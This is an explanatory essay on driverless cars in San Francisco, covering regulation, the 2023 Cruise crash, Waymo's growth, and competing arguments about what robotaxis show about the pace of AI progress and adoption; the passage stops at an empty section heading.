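# Driverless cars in San Francisco as evidence about AI progress

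## What robotaxis are and how they spread in San Francisco

A robotaxi is a driverless car that passengers hail through a phone app. Companies have sold robotaxi rides in San Francisco since 2022. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs by far the largest fleet, mostly white Jaguar SUVs with sensors on the roof. Most residents now treat these cars as ordinary traffic. Zoox, which Amazon owns, gives free rides in a much smaller fleet of boxy pods. Tesla also sells what it calls robotaxi rides in the city, but a person sits in the driver's seat.

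San Francisco's robotaxis have become a stock example in arguments about artificial intelligence, and people often cite the same facts about them to support different conclusions. Some conclude that AI is advancing fast, because the cars drive unsupervised in dense city traffic, which only people could do a decade or so ago. Others conclude that AI takes a long time to come into wide use, because Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and other cities still have no robotaxis. Still others think driving is too unusual a task to be much evidence about AI in general.

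### Level 4 and driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale for automated cars, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and describes how the person and the system divide the work. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must constantly watch the road and correct its mistakes. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions, such as slow freeway traffic, and lets the driver look away, but the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving under stated conditions and needs nobody to supervise it or take over. If it meets something it can't handle, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system would do the same under all conditions.

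The driverless cars in San Francisco are Level 4, so they can drive themselves only under the "stated conditions". Engineers call these conditions the operating domain, meaning the places, road types, weather and hours in which a company has designed its system to drive and a regulator permits it to. A domain can be quite narrow. For example, a 2024 version of the California DMV's list of approved domains shows that Nuro, a company that develops driverless vehicles, was allowed to drive in two counties south of San Francisco, at any hour, in light rain and up to moderate fog, at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

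Level 2 systems cause most of the confusion, because the good ones look like Level 4 to a passenger. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and turn through an entire trip, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and catches its errors. A smooth ride is therefore weak evidence that the car could have driven alone. Judging that requires knowing how often the driver would have had to step in over many thousands of miles, and California doesn't collect those figures for Level 2. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* notes that the state's test reports leave out every system below Level 3.

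The levels also don't measure how well a system drives. Level 4 means that the system does all of the driving, though it may do it badly.

A Waymo car drives by repeating a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) scan the surroundings. The software locates the car by matching the scan against a detailed map, made beforehand by the company, that marks lanes, curbs, signs and signals. Perception software, built on neural networks, turns the raw readings into a list of objects, such as cyclists and double-parked vans, with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates the paths each object might take over the next few seconds and how likely each path is. Planning software then chooses a path and speed that obey the traffic rules and keep clear of the objects' likely movements, and the steering and brakes carry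 out the choice. In recent versions, large neural networks do several of these jobs together. When the software cannot determine what to do with enough confidence, for instance at a blocked lane, the car can request remote assistance from a person who answers a question or suggests a path.

### Two state licenses and no city license

A robotaxi business in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run automated cars on public roads, and where and under what conditions. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also oversees limousines and app-based services such as Uber, decides whether the company may carry passengers in those cars and charge for the rides.

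Under the DMV's permit system, a company must test with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, before it can apply for deployment, the agency's word for commercial use. Updated rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two steps for ordinary cars, according to a summary reprinted in Sierra Daily News. The company must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

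The CPUC issues its own permits. Companies in its pilot programs may carry passengers but may not charge them. The deployment programs, which the CPUC (2020) created in November 2020, allow fares and shared rides. Each type of program has one version with a safety driver and one without. Permit holders must file quarterly reports on their operations, and those operating without a driver must also have a plan for protecting passengers, as the CPUC explained when it admitted Waymo to the driverless pilot. Most public ridership figures come from these reports.

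Waymo logged more than 13 million testing miles and received seven approvals over nine years before it could charge for driverless rides in 2023, according to *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (Kachwala, Roy and Kirkham, 2025).

San Francisco has almost no say over robotaxis. California lets cities regulate taxis, but robotaxi companies operate as charter-party carriers, a legal class that includes limousines and is regulated by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a city planning and funding body, says the city has no role in permitting. The city can still lobby. Its Board of Supervisors and mayor passed a unanimous resolution on automated vehicles in December 2022, and its transport agencies have sent comments to the DMV, the CPUC and federal regulators since then.

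In September 2025 SFCTA staff also presented their own permitting scheme, with five stages running from testing with a safety driver to unrestricted commercial service. Each stage would limit territory, fleet size and hours. A company would advance based on its record of collisions, unplanned stops, interference with emergency crews and stranded cars that had to be retrieved, and after a setback it could drop back a stage without losing its permit. The city can't impose any of this, but the scheme shows what it would ask for if it could.

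### The first driverless rides, 2022 and 2023

Waymo and General Motors-controlled Cruise led the way in bringing robotaxis to San Francisco. On February 28, 2022, the CPUC (2022) let both charge fares if a safety driver was in the car. Insurance Journal's *California Allows Cruise, Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2022) reported that Cruise could operate on some streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, while Waymo could drive at up to 65 miles per hour in parts of San Francisco and neighboring San Mateo County. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain, which is a real restriction in San Francisco.

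Companies then began carrying passengers without a safety driver. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* dates the first driverless deployment permit to June 2, 2022. It went to Cruise, which soon began charging for late-night driverless rides in a limited part of the city. Waymo got its driverless pilot permit on November 18, 2022, which let it carry the public without a driver but only for free. Waymo (2023) reported that it had been giving thousands of residents driverless rides at all hours since late 2022.

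By the summer of 2023, both companies had limited permission to operate and had asked the CPUC to let them run paid driverless service across San Francisco, day and night. City officials objected, mainly because stalled cars had gotten in the way of fire crews and buses. On August 10, after hours of public testimony, the commissioners approved both requests 3 to 1. Six days later, the city asked the CPUC to suspend the decision, and in September it asked for a rehearing. Neither request stopped the service.

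A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The DMV, which could move faster than the city, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. That left Cruise, which was already in the national news, with at most 50 driverless cars on the road by day and 150 at night.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing at Fifth and Market streets, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over and clear the lane after a side impact, so the car started moving again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 miles per hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

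Cruise handled the aftermath badly. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, they played or tried to play video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. A review that Cruise later commissioned from a law firm found that connection problems had spoiled the video in some of the meetings. The DMV said it first heard of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage only on October 13. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

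On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise parked its driverless cars nationwide within days, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. Over the next year Cruise incurred a $112,500 penalty from the CPUC, a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted to filing a false report. In December 2024 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, said it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

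Cruise had working driverless cars, but it left the market for reasons that were partly about the cars and partly about trust and money. A human driver caused the first impact, and few drivers of any kind could have avoided the second. The dragging was a software failure that ordinary test miles were unlikely to reveal, because it required a rare accident followed by a routine maneuver. But Cruise lost its permits at least as much because of the concealment as because of the dragging, and General Motors attributed its exit to the time and money needed to build up the business.

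### Waymo's growth since 2024

With Cruise gone, Waymo ran the only paid robotaxi service in San Francisco. It dropped its waitlist there in June 2024, letting anyone with the app ride. By August it had about 300 cars in the area, and its service covered 55 square miles, from Fisherman's Wharf to the Serramonte Center mall in Daly City, according to Waymo's *Expanding destinations for San Francisco and Los Angeles riders* (2024). San Francisco's land area is about 47 square miles, so the service already covered the city, and nearly all the territory added since lies outside it.

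Waymo opened freeway trips to selected riders in November 2025, across more than 260 square miles of the Bay Area, and added San José's airport at the same time, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Until then, its cars had to take surface streets down the Peninsula, which made long trips too slow to be useful for many people. By the time of the expansion, the Bay Area fleet had grown to about 1,000 cars. Waymo suspended freeway service for more than two months in mid-2026, and the DMV barred it from November 11, 2026, after Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

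San Francisco lacks power over robotaxis except at San Francisco International Airport, which it owns. Waymo needed a permit from the airport to operate there, and got one in September 2025. The permit set out phases, beginning with a Waymo employee at the wheel and no passengers. Public rides began in early 2026, at first only to and from the rental car center, a short train ride from the terminals. The city had asked the state to set similarly gradual terms for its streets, without success.

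On August 14, 2026, the CPUC approved the largest expansion of territory so far, Waymo's plan to serve the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and most of urban Southern California down to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, notes that the DMV had cleared the same areas the year before, so Waymo waited months for the second approval. The new Bay Area territory includes the North Bay, the East Bay and the South Bay. Waymo said it would enter gradually, and the approved area is a poor guide to where people can hail a car. After the decision, the area Waymo lists in its CPUC filings jumped from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, the newsletter writer Ben Hubbard (2026) treats the jump more as a sign of Waymo's plans than as a measure of growth.

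The best recent figures for the service date from September 1, 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relays a Bloomberg table that lists more than 1,200 Waymo cars and more than 330 square miles for "San Francisco". That area is seven times the size of the city, so the row must describe the whole Bay Area service. Late in October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five regions, including the Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. In about two years, the service's territory increased sixfold and its fleet fourfold, with most of that growth before the end of 2025. From then until September 2026, both grew by roughly a quarter.

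Rides are harder to count, because the public version of the CPUC data redacts the number of trips in each neighborhood and gives only the statewide total. Hubbard's figure for September 2026 is 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day. That was Waymo's busiest month in the state, up 50% from just over a million rides in September 2025. In Herger's table, the Bay Area had a little over half of Waymo's California cars. If those cars were as busy as the ones in Los Angeles, they gave about 850,000 of September's rides. This is a rough guess, and it includes some trips that began and ended outside San Francisco, in places like Palo Alto and San José.

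Growth has also been uneven. Weekly rides in California fell in May and June 2026, then fell further to about 288,000 in July and August. They rose to about 357,000 in September, only 8% above the previous peak in April. Hubbard links the summer dip to the freeway suspension, and the timing fits. How fast the service appears to be growing therefore depends on which months are compared.

### What Zoox and Tesla offer

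Zoox's vehicle has no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals. Four passengers sit face to face, and the car can travel in either direction without turning around. In November 2025 the company announced free rides in a few San Francisco neighborhoods for people who had joined a waiting list. The service has expanded several times since, and by early December 2026 it covered much of the city, including the Sunset and Richmond districts in the west, from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m. every day, according to *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026). Only members of the waitlist program could ride, and Zoox had given no date for opening the service to everyone else.

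Zoox can't yet charge for those rides. A car without manual controls must first meet federal safety standards written for cars with human drivers, or get an exemption. Zoox initially certified that its vehicle met the standards, then withdrew the claim after an NHTSA investigation. In July 2026 it won the first exemption to allow paid rides in a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel, capped at 2,500 vehicles a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). Zoox now charges in Las Vegas, but in California it also needs a DMV deployment permit and the CPUC's permission to collect fares, and in September 2026 it had neither. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* put Zoox's whole fleet at about 100 vehicles, against nearly 4,000 for Waymo, so the cap doesn't limit Zoox yet.

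Tesla opened a ride-hailing service in the Bay Area at the end of July 2025, under the kind of charter-party permit that limousine firms hold. An employee sits behind the wheel and uses the same sort of driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to car owners. Electrek's *Tesla's robotaxis officially powered by human drivers as it launches ride hailing* (2025) called this the exact same service as that of an Uber driver who owns a Tesla, and the comparison is accurate in regulatory terms. At the launch, the CPUC said Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, paid or unpaid, with or without a driver, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. Tesla had a DMV permit to test with a safety driver, but a testing permit doesn't cover a passenger business.

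Under this arrangement, Tesla's Bay Area rides fall outside the reporting rules for autonomous vehicles, as a CPUC official confirmed to Electrek (2026) in March 2026. So there are no public quarterly figures on how well Tesla's software performs on San Francisco's streets or how often the drivers step in.

In June 2026 every car in Tesla's San Francisco ride-hail service still had a human driver, according to *Tesla Ride-Hail Vehicle Spotted with SFO Airport Permit*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Tesla also runs a paid robotaxi service in Texas and Florida. *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026) described that service in September 2026 as limited, using self-driving Model Y SUVs, some with human backup drivers aboard. Claims about "Tesla's robotaxis" may therefore not apply to its San Francisco service.

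### Capability, reliability and diffusion

Arguments about these cars often confuse capability, reliability and diffusion. Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, reliability is how rarely it fails at the task, and diffusion is how widely people use it. Waymo and Cruise established capability in San Francisco in 2022, when their cars carried members of the public through the city with no one in the driver's seat, but those rides established very little about reliability or diffusion.

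A car that completed 99 rides in 100 without a serious mistake would make a very impressive demonstration. But at September's pace of 51,000 rides a day in California, cars with that record would make about 510 serious mistakes every day. To run a large service, a company has to reduce the failure rate by several more factors of ten, and the last of those can take far longer than getting the car to drive in the first place. A growing fleet can also have more failures each year even as each ride becomes safer.

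Mileage can be good evidence about reliability but misleading evidence about diffusion. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, while the number of rides fell by 3%. Hubbard calculates that the cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles. Waymo calls all of them "rider-only" miles, meaning that there was no human driver, whether or not there was a passenger. The empty miles are good evidence about reliability, since an empty car can hit a cyclist as easily as a full one. But they are not evidence of diffusion, and the rise in total mileage would wrongly suggest that use had grown.

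Cruise went from a few hundred cars in service to none within days when the DMV suspended its permits. The cars could still drive as well as before, but officials had changed their judgment of how the cars behaved in a rare emergency and whether the company would tell the truth about it.

Waymo's nine years of permits are more ambiguous, and people who disagree about AI interpret them differently. The cars may have been ready early on and held back by slow institutions, or Waymo may have needed most of that time to make failures rarer, in which case faster approval would have put worse cars on the street. The 13 million test miles suggest that a good part of the time went into improving the cars. But the DMV and the CPUC took most of a year between them to clear the same Bay Area territory in 2025 and 2026, when Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco at all hours, so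 paperwork was probably the main cause of that delay.

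## The view that driverless cars are a milestone of fast AI progress

People who call San Francisco's driverless cars a milestone usually start by pointing out that twenty years ago, economists who studied automation treated driving in traffic as a standard example of work that computers couldn't take over. Waymo's cars now do that work all day. Supporters of this view conclude that the economists' reasoning must have contained a mistake, and that other confident claims about the limits of AI may contain the same one.

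### The left turn across traffic

The most quoted example comes from *The New Division of Labor*, a 2004 book by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They ranked tasks by how easily a computer could do them, with arithmetic at the easy end, because people can write down its rules, and driving near the hard end. A driver turning left against oncoming traffic has to pick out the cars, signals, storefronts and trees, estimate where each one is, and judge which are dangerous. Levy and Murnane thought it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce this. Frey and Osborne quoted that sentence in *The Future of Employment* (2013).

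Left turns without a green arrow were a sensible example to choose because they are hard for people too. In Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, the Waymo engineer Nathaniel Fairfield called them "one of the trickiest things you can do in driving."

The example also rested on a 2003 argument by Levy, Murnane and a third economist, David Autor, that computers could replace people only at tasks that follow explicit rules. They drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can tell, which he had illustrated with the skill of a driver. By this reasoning, programmers can't write instructions for driving if drivers can't fully explain how they do it.

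In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) called Levy and Murnane's book by far the best work on the subject when it came out, but drew "important lessons about digital progress" from how soon Google's cars began to overturn its conclusion about driving. In *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, on his blog Memex, the newspaper columnist John Naughton admitted that ten years earlier he too would have listed city driving among the things computers couldn't do. He didn't expect to see driverless cars on the roads any time soon, but he thought Google's car was important because it showed an "urgent need to revise our assumptions" about machines.

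In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, the Oxford economist Susskind (2018) puts driving first in a list of tasks that Autor and his co-authors had wrongly placed out of machines' reach. The list also includes legal writing, medical diagnosis and identifying a bird from a glimpse. Other economists had explained these mistaken predictions by saying that computers were now uncovering the unspoken rules that people follow. Susskind disagrees, pointing out that machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and that those rules may look nothing like a person's. If he is right, people's inability to explain a skill is a poor reason to think that a machine can't acquire it.

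This fits the cars fairly well. Their neural networks learned the left turn from examples, and nobody wrote a complete set of rules for it.

Retellings tend to overstate how firm the 2004 prediction was. Frey and Osborne describe Levy and Murnane as asserting that driving in traffic was "insusceptible to automation." But in the longer passage that Naughton quotes, Levy and Murnane wrote that putting a driver's knowledge into software was "at present enormously difficult" and that computers couldn't "easily" substitute for drivers. They underestimated how soon that would change, which is a smaller mistake than calling driverless cars impossible.

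### From the desert to Lombard Street

Levy and Murnane had recent evidence for their view. On March 13, 2004, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the desert between Barstow, California, and Primm, Nevada. DARPA offered $1 million to the first team to finish the 142-mile course within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the farthest any of them got was 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014).

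In the fall of 2005, five vehicles finished DARPA's 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours. In 2007, DARPA moved the contest to a mock city in Victorville, California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws and deal with other moving cars. Six of the 11 teams completed it.

Google's founders then set their own team a harder test on public roads. They drew up ten 100-mile routes around the Bay Area, including the switchbacks of San Francisco's Lombard Street. An attempt didn't count if the safety driver at the wheel steered or braked even once. According to the *New Yorker* article that Naughton excerpts, the team took a year and a half to complete all ten.

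Ordinary traffic in San Francisco is much harder to drive in than the desert. A steep hill can hide a cross street until the car has nearly reached it. A double-parked delivery truck can force a car to edge into the oncoming lane, and pedestrians often don't wait for the light. *Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a Waymo ride in which people jaywalked in front of the car. The car stopped promptly, and the human driver behind it honked.

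### The argument in steps

Proponents of this view first argue that city driving combines several abilities that researchers once found hard to automate even separately. The car has to perceive its surroundings, predict what other people will do, and act on both immediately. At 30 miles per hour it covers 44 feet every second, so a correct decision made two seconds late may be useless.

Skeptics granted that a car could learn to handle ordinary traffic, but said that rare events would keep a person at the wheel. They considered this their best objection. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) describes drivers near Ann Arbor, Michigan, who regularly cross a double-yellow line at rush hour to line up for a left turn. Raj Rajkumar, who led Carnegie Mellon University's research on autonomous cars, said there was "an endless list of these cases"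 in which people know when to bend or break the rules.

Levy and Murnane had raised a similar objection in *Dancing with Robots* (2013), when Google's cars were already on the road. They asked readers to imagine a softball rolling into the street. A laser sensor detects a small, harmless object, but an experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after the ball. They thought that city driving required a great deal of this kind of common sense, and that Google had made the job easier by giving the car hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and a human driver for emergencies.

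The third step is that the cars now drive without that human driver. Waymo counted more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, through the end of June 2026. An event that happens once every 300,000 miles, more than most people drive in twenty years, would have happened to those cars about 900 times. If the list of awkward cases had to be finished before anyone could remove the driver, the cars should not have been able to drive this many miles without one.

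But it's unclear how the cars got past Levy and Murnane's objection. They may have learned much of the common sense the two had in mind, or driving may need less of it than the two supposed. A car that slows down whenever something unexpected enters the road will usually avoid a child chasing a ball, whether or not its software connects balls with children. The cars also still have detailed maps and can ask a remote worker for help. Remote assistance works much like the airport kiosk Levy and Murnane described, which sends customers to a desk agent when they give an unforeseen answer. The problem of bending rules also remains, since Waymo's cars still keep to posted speed limits on freeways where most people exceed them.

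The last step is the general conclusion that people should put less trust in confident claims about what AI can't do. The cars are the strongest evidence against claims that share the premise of the 2004 prediction, that a machine can do only what people can explain. They are weaker evidence against claims with other grounds, such as a shortage of training data. Susskind's list of failed predictions strengthens the case because it covers several unrelated tasks, but it leaves out predictions that have held up. In 2013 Levy and Murnane also named moving furniture into an apartment as human work, and people still do nearly all of it.

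Some admirers of the cars do not treat them as evidence about AI in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long surveys of AI news, is about as enthusiastic about the cars as anyone. Before the public could ride from San Francisco's airport, he wrote that they are "vastly safer than human drivers" and will change a great deal "even if the rest of AI doesn't prove that disruptive soon." He thinks people overlook them because the rollout has been slow and other AI news has crowded them out. But when a critic compared the cars with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, he rejected the comparison. A self-driving car, he wrote, is "a normal technology," and people can recover from its failures. He argues that the cars themselves are a major achievement, while it is mostly writers like Naughton and Susskind who draw conclusions from them about AI in general.

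### How fast rides have grown

The case also rests on Waymo's growth. By Waymo's and Alphabet's counts, Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week across the United States in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo put the number at more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it announced a $16 billion funding round.

These periods can be compared by their doubling times. Rides grew 25-fold from May 2023 to April 2025, which is about 4.6 doublings in 23 months, or one every five months. The table gives the same calculation for the later figures. Its last row uses the California filings that Hubbard analyzed, because they run to September 2026.

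| Period | Area | Rides a week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to April 2025 | United States | 10,000 to 250,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | United States | 250,000 to 400,000 | 15 months |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | California | 238,000 to 357,000 | 21 months |

Growth has slowed a lot in percentage terms, but in absolute terms it sped up, at least until February 2026. Waymo added about 10,000 weekly rides per month in the first period and about 15,000 per month in the second. Both trends are normal for a business that started from almost nothing. Anyone who extended the early curve, with rides doubling every five months, would have predicted a million rides a week in February 2026 and been badly wrong.

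Waymo also said that its annual rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million. This looks faster than the growth in the table because annual totals in effect compare the middle of one year with the middle of the next, so the comparison includes part of the earlier boom.

California is Waymo's largest market, but Waymo's ridership has probably grown faster nationally than in California since February, because most of the newly opened cities are in other states. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February and 15 cities by the end of October. According to the fleet counts in Herger's table, California had somewhat more than half of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars in September. If the rest were as busy as California's, Waymo gave about 600,000 rides a week nationally, and the doubling time since February was about a year. Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, so this estimate probably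 overstates both national ridership and its growth.

Mowshowitz was unimpressed even by the growth at the time he wrote, asking, "7% growth per month? That's it?" Rides double in a little over ten months at that rate, which most companies would welcome, but he was comparing it with how fast he thought the service could grow.

### Cars, permits and the passage of time

Each car can give only so many rides a day, so ride counts depend on how many cars Waymo can buy and get permission to use, as well as on how well the cars drive. Mowshowitz writes that, apart from regulatory barriers in places such as New York City, "it all comes down to being able to get enough cars."

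By spending money on more vehicles, Waymo could return to nearly its early rate of growth in rides even if its software didn't improve at all. The company intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 in October 2026, and will pay for them partly with a $5 billion loan (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). On that schedule, the fleet would double about every six months.

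Adding cars doesn't always increase rides, though. In California, Waymo's cars drove 50% more miles with no ride assigned in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while rides fell slightly. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into position for new territory. If the fleet did outgrow demand, a shortage of cars was no longer limiting rides in California that summer.

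Money and permits also depend partly on how well the cars drive. Lenders probably wouldn't finance 20,000 cars that needed drivers, and California requires testing before it lets a company deploy. The growth in rides is therefore decent evidence that the cars had become good enough to attract capital and win approval, though it is a poor measure of how quickly they are still improving.

The milestone also doesn't show how long the work took. Google's team completed its ten Bay Area routes within the project's first few years, but the public couldn't ride through San Francisco without a safety driver until 2022. The *New Yorker* article helps explain the gap. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Google project, said that the car could drive only about 50,000 freeway miles without human help before making a major mistake, and that nobody would accept such a risk. A fleet with that record would have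 made about 5,400 major mistakes over the 270 million miles Waymo has now driven.

Whether this progress seems fast therefore depends largely on the starting and finishing points chosen. Google announced its self-driving Priuses six years after Levy and Murnane's book, but another 12 years passed before San Franciscans could ride with nobody at the wheel. Even if the left-turn example teaches people to doubt claims that computers can't do something, it gives them no particular reason to trust predictions that computers soon will. Frey and Osborne quoted the left-turn passage to show how badly experts had underestimated computers, and argued in the same paper that computers would soon take over truck driving. Thirteen years later, people still drive nearly all trucks.

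## The view that driverless cars show how slowly AI reaches the world

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, dates the start of work on self-driving to long before Google's Priuses. In an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why it had taken a decade. Karpathy answered that it was "not even near done" and pointed to a truck that drove itself on roads in a 1986 demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University. He would call the work finished when people no longer have to get a driver's license, and by his account it had already lasted almost forty years.

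Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. But Waymo couldn't charge San Franciscans for driverless rides until 2023. Karpathy told Patel that he is now "very unimpressed by demos," because in some fields a dependable product is much harder to build than an impressive demonstration.

Some arithmetic shows why he learned so little from that ride. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles on average. On a ten-mile trip, about nine in ten passengers would see no serious mistakes. A car that made one only once in a million miles would be 10,000 times more reliable, but a passenger could hardly tell the two apart from one trip.

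### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work of turning a demonstration into a product a "march of nines," after the nines in success rates of 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, and Karpathy says each takes about the same amount of work.

The late stages seem unrewarding because each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same effort but prevents fewer failures per mile. Going from one failure in 10 miles to one in 100 prevents nine failures in every 100 miles, while going from one in 100,000 to one in a million prevents nine in every million miles. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles may look nearly finished, but it has made only two of the five tenfold cuts between one failure in 10 miles and one in a million.

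Karpathy recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. If every step took the same time, all five would take between 8 and 12.5 years. But he said each nine takes the same amount of work, so a company that doubled its engineering capacity before each new step would finish each one in half the time of the one before. If the rare problems were harder than the common ones, each step might instead take 50% longer than the last.

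| First step | Later steps | Total for five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | Same length | 8 years |
| 2.5 years | Same length | 12.5 years |
| 2 years | Each half as long as the last | 4 years |
| 2 years | Each 50% longer than the last | 26 years |

The two bottom rows begin with the same two years of progress, so someone watching the project after those two years couldn't know whether it would take four years in all or 26. The number of steps also depends on the target, and requiring one failure in ten million miles would add a sixth.

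Each added nine of reliability plausibly takes about the same amount of work. Once engineers have fixed the common problems, they need about ten times as many miles to find each rarer one, but by then they usually have more cars and better tools for finding them. Still, Karpathy drew this rule of thumb from one company, whose cars in San Francisco still have a person at the wheel, and he wasn't sure whether the count was two nines or three. Testing the rule would require a long series of failure rates measured in the same way, which no company has published. The rule is a good explanation of why the gap between demonstration and service was long, but a poor way to predict how long the next such gap will be.

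It is also unclear how reliable the public will require driverless cars to be. In October 2025, after a Waymo car allegedly ran over a cat in San Francisco, a Semafor columnist wrote that the cars were astonishingly good compared with human drivers but "not even remotely good enough."

### Driving as a "normal technology"

Karpathy explains why driverless cars took so long. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driverless cars to argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organizations to use the products. They argue that rapid invention doesn't make the other two stages rapid.

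As an example, they compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. Both improved through a feedback loop. AlphaZero played against itself, learned from the games, and then played better games. Self-driving companies improved their software until it could handle more realistic conditions, then used the better data from those conditions to improve it again. AlphaZero took a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades. Losing a chess game harms no one, so the program could play as many games as its computers allowed. A car company can't safely put 10,000 half-ready cars on the road to collect data, so each round of the loop can be only a little larger than the one before.

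If this is right, a laboratory can't perfect such a system in private and then release it, because perfecting it requires lessons that come from use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts this view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. The commentary also cites Waymo, whose development goes back twenty years, as an example of the slow loop.

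Narayanan and Kapoor find a similar gap between testing and use in medicine. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals found the error only by using the tool on patients.

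They also argue that caution has helped companies commercially. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and leads the market. Cruise deployed more aggressively and closed, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They leave open how Tesla's approach will affect its business. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had Alphabet's money. But Cruise's closure is a serious problem for the view that a bolder company could have skipped the slow years.

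Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, agrees that better AI isn't enough to deploy driverless cars safely at scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He has an interest in this view, because Waymo's head start is worth more if its rivals can't use newer models to catch up.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who was happy to call a self-driving car a normal technology, objects to extending the label to AI as a whole. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he writes that AI might turn out to be normal if progress stalls soon, but that he finds this unlikely and thinks it "quite poor form" to treat it as a baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because the limits they describe apply to building products and putting them to use. Impressive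 new models are therefore weak evidence against their argument, while rapid, unsupervised use of AI in work where mistakes have serious consequences would be much stronger evidence.

### Small fleets and abandoned companies

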